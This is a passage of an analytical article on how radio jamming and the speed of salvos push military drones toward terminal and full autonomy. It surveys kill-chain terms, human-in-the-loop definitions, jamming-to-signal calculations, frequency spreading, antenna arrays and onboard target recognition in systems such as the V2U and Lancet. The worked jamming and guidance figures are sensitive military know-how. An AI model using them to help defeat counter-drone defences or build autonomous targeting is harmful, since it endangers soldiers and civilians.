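# How jamming and speed push weapons toward autonomy, and what this does to human control

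## What do human control and autonomy mean in a weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack a target without further human action once someone has switched it on. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. The US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome defend against incoming fire and work faster than any crew could follow. More recently, smaller attack drones have gained the same ability. In February 2025 Russia fielded one, the V2U, that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous.

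Most weapons with software fall short of that. A person does part of the work and a machine does the rest, and much of the argument about human control is about which part each does.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces break an attack into a sequence of steps called the "kill chain". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces a newer edition that changes how the service handles unplanned targets.) In plainer words, and with steering as a separate step because it matters so much for drones, the steps are find, identify, select, steer, strike and assess.

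Suppose a unit wants to stop enemy vehicles from using a road behind the front. A reconnaissance drone films the road. A soldier watching the video can recognize that a dark patch under the trees is a vehicle, and so can automatic target recognition, which is software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor images. The unit must then identify the vehicle and determine exactly where it is. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type it is, and what it intends. Software can often match a shape or a radar emission to a type. Intent is harder to identify, and the Air Force asks for it only "when possible". Meanwhile, a person or a sensor has to keep the vehicle in view, because if the track breaks, the unit must identify it again and perhaps find it again.

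Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object. In Air Force practice, staff check the object against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (orders on when a force may fire), estimate the harm to anyone nearby, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. This can be the longest step. A machine that selects targets only compares what its sensors pick up with criteria that people gave it earlier, and attacks if the object fits. Iron Dome, for instance, detects an object by radar and then uses its direction and speed to determine whether it is a threat, according to *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons.

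The unit now sends an attack drone. This may be a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap drone whose pilot sees through its camera. The pilot can fly it all the way into the vehicle, or mark the vehicle on the screen and let onboard software steer the drone through the last part of its flight, which is called terminal guidance. The warhead may detonate on command or on contact with the hull. A second drone then flies past, and an analyst or an image-comparison program judges whether the vehicle is out of action.

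A person or a machine can do each step, in almost any combination. The steps also sometimes overlap. When the same aircraft spots a target and carries the weapon, finding and identifying happen nearly at once, and the Air Force notes that approval may also be faster.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a shorter set of terms, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the usual definitions. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets without needing anyone to intervene.

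These terms are not applied consistently. *Warfare* classes a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot, but fires only at a target a person has chosen, as "on the loop". Under the Congressional Research Service's scheme, the same rifle has a human in the loop because a person chose the target. *Warfare* also considers a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a given area. It says the gun's commander is not on the loop, despite being able to switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself once it is on, and because a person's ability to monitor it and react is so far behind the machine's. That seems sensible, but it depends on how fast the gun works and how well the commander can see, which the label does not specify.

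Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace part of the trouble with the phrase "in the loop" to its metaphor. In robotics, the loop is a circuit that carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the motors. In ordinary speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. The phrase can therefore describe both a soldier who receives a video feed and a soldier who must consent before anything fires. Wilson and colleagues, who write about AI decision systems generally, ask instead what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

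The labels also don't specify which step a machine has taken over. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) propose naming each function separately. They compare an arrangement in which a person identifies a target and a machine tracks it with one in which a machine finds the target and a person tracks it. They consider the second much more fraught, even though the person acts later in it, closer to the strike. The person tracking the target then relies on the machine's identification of it.

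In the 2026 fighting against Iran, US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer cited in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. US military leaders maintain that people make the final decision on each strike. Presumably many staffs worked in parallel, so we can't tell from the rate how long anyone spent on a given target, and we can't tell from the phrase "in the loop" either.

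### Selecting a target and steering to one

Target selection gives a firmer dividing line. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on these weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "a human operator"; the 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A weapon that can select its own targets still counts as autonomous if its crew can stop it, and the Department calls this kind "operator-supervised".

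A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to engage only the targets that an operator has selected. The Department expressly allows terminal guidance in such weapons, as long as the operator decides what to attack. If the pilot of an FPV drone marks a truck and the software flies the last stretch after the radio fails, the drone is semi-autonomous. A drone ordered to fly up the same road and attack whatever truck it recognises is autonomous, because no person chose that particular truck. This classification doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. The last few seconds of the two flights might look identical from the ground, since neither drone would have a pilot or a radio signal.

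An operator may also select a group of targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so a drone that may attack any tank of a certain model is selecting its own targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in between. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes ago, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, but the definition doesn't settle whether that choice still allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one at a time.

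Some existing weapons are semi-autonomous, some are autonomous, and some can be either. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, Just Security reports that operators chose the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight even after losing the pilot's signal. The V2U reportedly goes through the whole chain with no operator. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Altius is then semi-autonomous more because of how operators use it than because of its hardware, which makes it hard for outsiders to classify any single strike. Analysts still disagree about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 UN report linked to attacks in Libya without a data connection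 to an operator. Its maker denies that it acted autonomously.

Lundgren and Wood object that the American definition, which they call the "standard view", is too broad to be much use by itself. It covers missiles that home on radars, systems that intercept other missiles, and even landmines (which the directive separately excludes). Their objection is fair, because the definition groups a gun that shoots down unmanned rockets with a drone that hunts people, and the two raise very different worries. But the definition does at least focus on the right step.

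### Live control and prior control

Control also differs in timing. *Live control* is a person's ability to redirect or stop a weapon while it is in use. The FPV pilot exercises live control by turning the drone away when a civilian steps out beside the truck. *Prior control* consists of limits that people set before use, such as the permitted types of target, the area and the duration. A commander exercises prior control by releasing a radar-hunting drone over one stretch of coast for half an hour and allowing it to attack only radars, even if nobody can contact it afterwards.

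American policy accepts both. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" the directive requires means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or, if they can't, to end it or get further input from the operator. A weapon needs a working connection to get further input, but not to end the engagement.

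Some military researchers would rely mostly on prior control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase long common in diplomacy and ethics, assumes a kind of micro-management that stops making sense as machines do more. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. This is difficult to apply to machines because a good subordinate understands what the leader meant, even in situations the leader never thought of. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles that mission command relies on.

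The landmine is the most minimal form of prior control, because people choose where to lay it and make no decisions after that. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a mine, once in place, cannot tell friend from foe and is difficult to control or recall. Limits set in advance are only as good as the forecast behind them, and a force falls back on live control when the forecast is wrong.

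### Does control make a force weaker or stronger?

With these distinctions in hand, the central question is simple to state: does keeping a person in control make a force weaker or stronger?

In economists' terms, control and capability are *substitutes* if more human control reduces military capability, and *complements* if it raises capability. They are plausibly substitutes when a gun crew must approve each shot while missiles are seconds away, because pausing for approval lets missiles through. They are plausibly complements when a pilot notices that the "tank" on the screen is a plywood decoy and saves the drone for a real one. The relationship may differ between steps of an attack, and between live and prior control.

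Research outside the military gives some reason to expect a mixed answer. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person made results worse where the AI outperformed people, but otherwise the pair did better than either alone. This is a demanding comparison, since a pair can lose to the better partner and still beat the weaker one, and findings about decision systems in general apply only loosely to combat. Still, they suggest that adding a person can go from helping to hurting as the software improves, in which case no answer would be permanent.

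Two pressures now make human control harder to maintain. The first is jamming, which means transmitting radio energy to drown out a signal that a receiver needs. A remotely flown drone depends on its control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries the operator's commands out and the video back. When an enemy jams a radio link, even an alert, well-trained operator with plenty of time may be unable to send the drone any commands. The second pressure is the salvo, a group of missiles or drones timed to arrive close together. Even when all their connections work, the defenders lack the minutes or seconds they need to consider each object before it hits.

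Jamming and speed shift different tasks from people to the machine. When jamming breaks a drone's control link, the pilot has often already chosen the target, so software may need to take over only the steering. Completing the last part of the flight without a working control link is called *terminal autonomy*, and under the American definition it doesn't necessarily make the drone an autonomous weapon. A defender facing a fast salvo of missiles can't choose individual targets in advance, because the missiles aren't there yet. People can decide beforehand only what kind of object to shoot at, and the machine selects the individual targets. They can still stop the weapon, but that ability becomes less useful as the salvo leaves them less time to act.

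Jamming and speed also call for different remedies. A link that resists jamming restores the drone pilot's full live control, but it doesn't help a crew with ten seconds to sort forty incoming objects. Earlier warning helps that crew by giving it more time, which is no use to a pilot whose screen has gone blank.

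## How does jamming cut a drone off from its operator?

A remotely flown drone can depend on three radio signals: commands from the operator, video sent back to the operator, and signals from navigation satellites such as GPS, which the drone uses to work out its position. The first two make up its control link. Jamming interferes with the receiver of a signal. When the commands are jammed, the operator's radio still transmits them, but the drone's receiver can no longer pick them out of the noise.

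If the command signal fails, the pilot can't steer the drone or call off the attack, even if the video is still clear. If the video fails, the drone still responds to the controls, but the pilot can't see where it is going and usually can't steer it effectively if it is small and flying fast and low. Losing satellite navigation matters most to a long-range drone on a programmed route, which drifts off course, and least to an FPV pilot flying by eye in good weather. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, writes that all but a few drones need a person to handle flight control, terminal guidance, navigation and the camera, so they lose all four when the control link breaks.

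Depending on their programming, some drones then fly on, and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that exploits the second response. Its crews jam a drone until it turns back, stop jamming until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. The unit also uses spoofing, sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. For a time, it could command Russian drones to reconnect to their operator. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

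### Why the link tends to fail near the target

Whether a receiver can still make out its signal depends on how strong the jamming is compared with the signal. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In free space, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. If an operator transmits with power Ps from a distance Rs, the drone receives an amount proportional to Ps/Rs². A jammer with power Pj at a distance Rj adds an amount proportional to Pj/Rj². With equal antennas, dividing the jamming by the signal gives:

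J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (Rs / Rj)²

Suppose the operator transmits at 1 watt, the jammer transmits at 10 watts, and the link works until the jamming reaching the drone is 100 times as strong as the signal. Coding and frequency changes can help a radio tolerate that much, while a simpler radio would fail sooner. The jammer's extra power supplies a factor of 10, so its shorter distance to the drone must supply the other 10. Because received power falls with the square of distance, the link breaks when the drone is about 3.2 times as far from its operator as from the jammer. If the drone is 10 km from its operator, that happens about 3.2 km from the jammer. With a 1-watt jammer, the link would hold until the drone was 1 km away from it.

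The table shows this drone flying toward a target 13.2 km from the operator, with the 10-watt jammer beside the target. The last column gives the ratio at the operator's video receiver, assuming the drone also sends its video at 1 watt.

| Drone to operator | Drone to jammer | J/S at the drone's command receiver | J/S at the operator's video receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 8.2 km | 4 | 1.4 |
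| 10 km | 3.2 km | about 100 | 5.7 |
| 12.2 km | 1 km | about 1,500 | 8.5 |
| 12.9 km | 300 m | about 18,500 | 9.6 |

The ratio at the drone rises several thousandfold over the last 8 km because the drone is flying away from its operator and toward the jammer. At the operator's video receiver, the ratio never exceeds 10 because the jammer is always at least as far from the operator as the drone is. The pilot can therefore be unable to steer the drone but still see the target getting closer on the screen.

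This asymmetry depends on the jammer being near the target and on both links tolerating interference equally well. Often the links don't, because video carries far more data than steering commands and is therefore harder to protect. An enemy can also place a jammer closer to the operator. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, describes video transmission as an acute vulnerability for both sides in Ukraine. If the video is analogue, anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency can also watch it and see where the drone is heading.

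### Losing the link without a jammer

A link can also fail near the target without jamming. Radio waves at the frequencies drones use travel in roughly straight lines, so the curve of the earth eventually blocks them. Over smooth ground, the distance to this radio horizon in kilometers is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. With the operator's antenna at 3 m and the drone at 100 m, the distance is 48 km. If the drone descends to 5 m, the distance shrinks to 16 km.

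Obstacles on real ground make the link much harder to keep. If a vehicle is parked 300 m behind a line of 15 m trees, and the operator is 10 km away on the other side, a drone descending toward the vehicle drops out of the operator's line of sight at about treetop height. Some of the signal still bends over the trees or passes through them, but much less of it arrives.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this and electronic warfare (the military term for jamming, spoofing and related techniques) as separate causes of failed missions. It notes that relays can partly solve the problem, but units don't always have one they can rely on.

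Terrain can also make jamming more effective. Trees between the drone and its operator weaken the operator's signal, but not the signal from a jammer next to the target. If the trees block 99% of the operator's signal, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) rises a hundredfold, and a jammer too weak to break the link in open terrain may now break it.

An attacking drone is usually lowest and closest to the jammer in the last seconds of its flight, when the pilot has to make the finest corrections. At 20 m/s, it crosses the last 300 m in 15 seconds. Signal delays already make these corrections difficult. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that they had delays of two to three seconds, during which a drone at that speed flies 40 to 60 m.

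Those seconds are also the pilot's last chance to abort. If the link drops, a drone with no other guidance will probably miss. One with terminal guidance may well hit the target anyway, and the pilot can't call it off.

### How the two sides jam each other

CSIS describes two main Russian methods. The first uses portable equipment to create a local "bubble" that jams everything within roughly 200 to 300 m of something valuable, to stop drones on their final approach. The second, long-range jamming, uses large generators and specialized equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas.

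The formula helps to explain why both exist. A jammer's reach grows only with the square root of its power, so increasing the power a thousandfold, from 10 watts to 10 kilowatts, extends the reach about 32 times. Covering a whole sector therefore takes big machines, which are expensive, and easy to locate because they transmit so strongly. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, one soldier says his side often sends one drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the others follow. Protecting a single vehicle, however, takes very little power, because the attacker has to come close to the jammer.

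*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia first responded to Ukraine's small drones with truck-mounted jammers. During 2023, jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to devices of 1 to 30 kg that a soldier can carry. Russia still has multi-kilowatt systems at army and fleet level, which suppress satellite communications above an altitude of about 2 km. Ukraine's jamming is less centralized and mostly covers the zone near the front.

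Drones that fly deep into Russia face a third obstacle. CSIS reports a 60 km wide strip of electronic warfare systems along the border, which a drone flying at 150 km/h would need 24 minutes to cross. A small drone can hold its last heading through a 300 m bubble of jamming and still hit a large target, but no drone can reliably reach its target after flying for 24 minutes without knowing its position. Long-range drones therefore need a way to find their position despite the jamming, such as comparing camera images with stored maps.

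Forces also jam their own drones. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones in shared airspace. A jammer blocks a frequency for everyone nearby, so units can avoid the problem only by telling each other which frequencies they are using and when. Kostiuk and colleagues say that Ukraine's decentralized arrangement makes this coordination harder. The Russians have had a similar problem. Earlier in the war, RUSI, a British defense think tank, found at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front and said that the crews tended not to coordinate their jamming, according to a summary in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*.

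### What had changed by late 2026

The most important change at the front has been in control frequencies. Molloy reports that in 2023, FPV control links mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 MHz. They have since spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, and jamming along the front doesn't cover all of it.

A jammer that has to cover more frequencies has less power for each one. If the 10-watt jammer from the earlier example spreads its power evenly over the roughly 50 MHz that contain the two older bands, only 0.2 watts falls in the drone's 1 MHz channel, and the link fails about 450 m from the jammer. If it covers 900 MHz instead, that distance drops to about 100 m. These numbers are idealized, but they show why manufacturers now need many more jammers to give the same protection. Video links have also moved from analogue to digital signals that hop between frequencies.

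The jamming side can also try spoofing, which means sending the drone false commands that don't need to overpower the real ones by brute force. But spoofing requires detailed knowledge of the drone's signal, which the drone's makers can change. Schwennesen judged Russian noise jamming far more effective than Russian attempts at systematic spoofing, and concluded that interference with control links had not broken Ukraine's small-drone fleet.

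Jamming against long-range drones mostly targets satellite navigation. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km away, so their signals arrive extremely weak, and a modest jammer on the ground can drown them out. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare reduced the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

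Russia has since made its own drones much harder to jam in this way. Its Shahed-type drones, which are long-range attack drones of Iranian design, carry antennas with several elements. By combining the signals these elements receive, the drone can suppress those from a jammer's direction and keep those from the satellites. With more elements, it can suppress more jammers at once.

*Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Kometa antennas with 20 elements were due that month. By November, *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) was describing versions with up to 32 elements and Russian orders for more than 100,000 of the navigation modules. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cites intelligence officials and experts who say Kyiv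 now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone.

Some drones get past the jamming. Ukrainian electronic warfare adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv block Shaheds that rely on GPS or a radio link, but that autonomous ones still strike the city. At the front, drones controlled through fibre-optic cables have no radio link to jam.

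A satellite link can also fail because the company that runs it switches it off. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that this quickly reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. Russian forces have been turning to mesh networks, in which drones and ground stations pass signals along to each other. Ukraine depends on Starlink too. In October, Euronews reported in *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) that outages were threatening Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones.

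Russia has also begun to put jammers on its drones. Ukraine shoots down many Shaheds with small interceptor drones, which pilots usually steer by remote control. According to the Euromaidan Press article *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, some Shaheds now carry a jammer at the rear to break that link. As with a jammer beside a parked tank, the pilot loses control just as the interceptor closes in, but here the target is moving. An American analyst cited in the article thinks early results look mixed.

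### How many drones does jamming stop?

Nobody has a reliable figure for drone losses to jamming, partly because it is hard to tell why a particular drone failed. A pilot's screen may fill with static because of a jammer, a hill blocking the signal or the failure of a cheap component. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, helps by showing the pilot both signal strength and the signal-to-noise ratio. A strong signal with a poor ratio suggests jamming, while a weak signal suggests distance or terrain. But when a drone drops behind trees in a jammed area, both the trees and the jamming disrupt the link, and any count has to attribute the loss to one of them.

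Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. These are estimates from interviews, and CSIS attributes the failures to pilot error, terrain and moving targets as well as jamming. The gap between ordinary and skilled pilots suggests that many failures have causes other than jamming, although skilled pilots are presumably also better at avoiding jamming.

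A first-hand account supports this. Jajcay, who wrote *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), served for six months on an FPV team in the Donbas. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* reports that he put the overall success rate at around 20 to 30%, for reasons including jamming, broken parts, bad weather, darkness and trees. This is only one team's experience, but Jajcay has no jammers to promote.

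The highest figures come from units that do the jamming. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* repeats a report from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, in which a Russian counter-drone unit said that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets near Bakhmut. The article also cites distance and terrain as causes. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps says in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses "up to" 95% of enemy drones. That is a best case, and the corps published it to mark a day honoring electronic warfare specialists. I would not trust either number as an average.

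Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites an ISW study, apparently from late 2024, which found that the share of Shahed-type drones "lost" to electronic warfare had risen to 45% over two months. "Lost" presumably means that the defenders stopped tracking a drone that nobody had shot down. Jamming is the likely cause in many cases, but engine failures and navigation errors could produce the same result.

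Total losses are even less useful for measuring the effect of jamming. RUSI's earlier estimate of about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month includes losses from every cause, and it is long out of date. Molloy puts Ukraine's average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month.

The most recent official count gives only an upper limit on the share of drones that jamming stops. Ukraine's General Staff said that in one week of November 2026 its forces shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and "neutralized" 91% of its other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The 91% may include drones that jamming sent off course, but guns, missiles and interceptors stopped many of the others, so jamming's share must be well below 91%. That share has probably also fallen since 2024. Kostiuk and colleagues found that as Russia's long-range drones became harder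 to jam, Ukraine relied less on electronic warfare and more on shooting them down.

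## How does a drone finish an attack once the link is lost?

Jamming cuts off the operator, but the drone's camera and any onboard computer still work. For terminal guidance, the pilot has to mark an object in the picture only once. Software then finds it again in each new video frame, and the drone turns toward it.

If the pilot draws a box around a truck on the screen, the software stores the pattern of pixels inside the box and searches the next frame for the closest match, starting near the truck's last position. At 30 frames a second and 20 m/s, the drone moves about 70 cm between frames, so the picture barely changes and the match is usually easy to find. As the truck grows on the screen, the software keeps replacing the stored pattern with a newer one. This can go wrong if a branch covers the truck for a second, because the newest pattern may then be mostly branch.

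A simple tracker like this can't distinguish a truck from a haystack and would follow either. It outputs only the object's position in the frame, which gives its direction from the drone. The flight controller, a small computer that stabilizes the drone and sets its motor speeds, uses that direction to steer. A drone that pointed straight at a moving truck would end up chasing it from behind, so better software aims ahead of the truck. Sailors use the same geometry to spot a collision, since two boats will meet if they get closer while the bearing between them stays the same.

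Terminal guidance also cuts the signal delay from two or three seconds to a small fraction of a second, because the camera and the steering are on the same aircraft.

But the pilot has to mark the target while the command link still works. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian systems could recognize targets from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 m earlier, and could lock on from up to 2 km in good conditions. Those ranges are enough when the jammed zone is 200 to 300 m wide, but not against the 10-watt jammer in the earlier example, which broke the command link 3.2 km out. At that distance, the pilot might see the truck on the screen but be unable to mark it. The drone would have to fly another 2.2 km to reach the usual lock-on range of about 1 km. That would take 110 seconds at 20 m/s, and a truck driving at 10 m/s would have moved 1.1 km by then.

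The earlier the link fails, the less it helps to automate only the steering, because the drone must also reach the right area and find the target there on its own.

### Finding the way and recognizing a target

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its speed and heading, but small errors accumulate. If its heading is off by 2 degrees, it will be 1.4 km off course after 40 km. To correct this, some drones carry pictures of the ground along the route. The computer matches the live camera image to these pictures and works out how far the drone has drifted. With a correction every kilometer, the same 2-degree error never puts the drone more than about 35 m off course. Cruise missiles have used versions of this method for decades. It works poorly where the ground has few features, such as over water or fresh snow, and where shelling has changed the landscape since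 the pictures were taken.

To build automatic target recognition, developers train a neural network on many images in which people have marked the tanks, trucks or other objects of interest. For each new frame, the network produces boxes, each with a category and a score for how closely the contents resemble that category. Someone has to choose the minimum score for a box to count as a detection. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false detections, such as tractors. A pilot who checks the boxes can dismiss a false detection at a glance, but if nobody checks them, the error may kill someone.

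A distant object is hard to recognize because it covers few pixels. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a 6 m truck is about 22 pixels long at 300 m, but only 7 at 1 km. A narrower lens makes the truck larger but shows less of the surroundings. Ukrainian companies are also limited to the cheap chips that a disposable drone can carry. According to CSIS, they train small models on small datasets and can quickly retrain the models when the other side changes its camouflage.

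### Who makes the last decision, and when?

Fielded drones combine these functions differently. The table illustrates how much time passes between the last human decision and the impact. The times are calculated rather than measured, and assume a speed of 20 m/s for the FPV drones in the first two rows and a 40 km flight at 100 km/h for the fixed-wing drones in the last two.

| Last human decision | Example | Time to impact | Can a person still stop the attack? |
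|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an object on the video | VGI-9, The Fourth Law's module | 25 seconds from 500 m | Yes, while the command link works |
| Confirming an object that software found | ZIR | 50 seconds from 1 km | Yes, while the command link works |
| Sending the drone to a chosen place, with target types already loaded | Molniya without a control antenna | 24 minutes | Only by shooting it down |
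| Sending the drone to search an area | V2U without an operator link | 24 minutes, plus any time spent searching | Only by shooting it down |

### A person picks the object

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A module on the drone takes over for the last 500 m. In the test, a pilot flew the drone out by hand and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The head of the test team said that humans select the target. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone.

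With the VGI-9, too, the pilot chooses the object and the module steers the drone to it. Foreign governments now pay for onboard targeting software in bulk. Germany, for example, is financing 50,000 FPV drones with software from the American firm Auterion (Chiu, 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine*).

A person can also choose the target much earlier. Russia's Lancet, a larger attack drone, works with a reconnaissance drone that sends video to a ground station. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) describes how the ground station selects a target and sends its coordinates and picture to the Lancet, either before launch or before the final approach. A person has then chosen a particular vehicle, as the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, but possibly many minutes before the strike.

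Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or software is steering a drone in its final approach. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature he called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job" at that stage. But when the manufacturer's publicity credited better software for a Lancet's attack on a naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the maneuvers looked more like a human pilot's.

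### Software finds the object and a person confirms it

Recognition software changes the pilot's job from finding a target to checking one. The Ukrainian system ZIR, for example, picks out possible targets in the video for a person to confirm. This helps a tired or inexperienced pilot, and it may let the pilot decide from farther away, when a truck is still a smudge that a person could overlook.

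Requiring the pilot's confirmation still leaves the drone dependent on radio. The video has to reach the pilot and the confirmation has to reach the drone, so jamming either link prevents confirmation. Designers must therefore decide whether the drone should turn away, keep circling or attack when it receives no answer. If it attacks, it has selected its own target, and the pilot's confirmation is required only where there is no jamming.

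Public descriptions often leave unclear whether a drone that loses its link continues toward a target the pilot already chose or chooses one itself. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to LB.ua's summary in *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its software distinguishes a specific target using a database, locks on and guides the drone to the hit, and the drone can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. This description fits both possibilities equally well.

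### The V2U searches for itself

Russia's V2U is the best-known drone that may do the whole search alone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR or GUR) published its examination of captured V2Us and stated that the drone can search for and select targets by itself.

Its navigation is better documented. Kohanets explains in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that the drone compares live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, it has only one satellite navigation module, which the agency took as a sign that Russia had probably given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. A downward-facing laser sensor may help by measuring the shape of the ground.

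The evidence about target selection is less direct. The V2U has a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run neural networks. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that together these can support navigation and also target detection, if the developers have trained the models well. The hardware therefore shows only that the drone could select targets, since the same parts would be there if it only navigated.

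A person could also take control of early V2Us. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports a mobile-internet router with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could fly the drone using its camera. Yet CSIS wrote in April 2026 that Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us had found no components for operator control. Both could be right, because photographs show that Russia changed the design over time. In September 2025, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, collected several reports of V2Us without any communication link. If Russia did remove the link, it gave up the ability to call off an attack, though jamming could have blocked the link anyway.

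The remaining evidence comes from how the drones behave in attacks. In May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian electronic warfare adviser, reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. He said they formed a circle before diving, using colors painted on their wings to keep track of one another, and struck near vehicles clustered at a parcel office and people at a market. Long War Journal treats the account with caution. If the drones chose those targets, their software may have confused civilian vehicles with military ones, or someone may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. If the mobile link was working, an operator could have picked the targets instead. The painted wings suggest that the drones used their cameras to fly together, but not whether the software or an operator chose the targets.

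### The Molniya without an antenna

The Molniya began as a much simpler weapon that volunteers built in garages from foam and plywood, and Russia put the design into mass production. According to CSIS, it was in combat by May 2024 as a cheap fixed-wing drone with a range of 30 to 40 km, and a later twin-engine model can reach 80 km.

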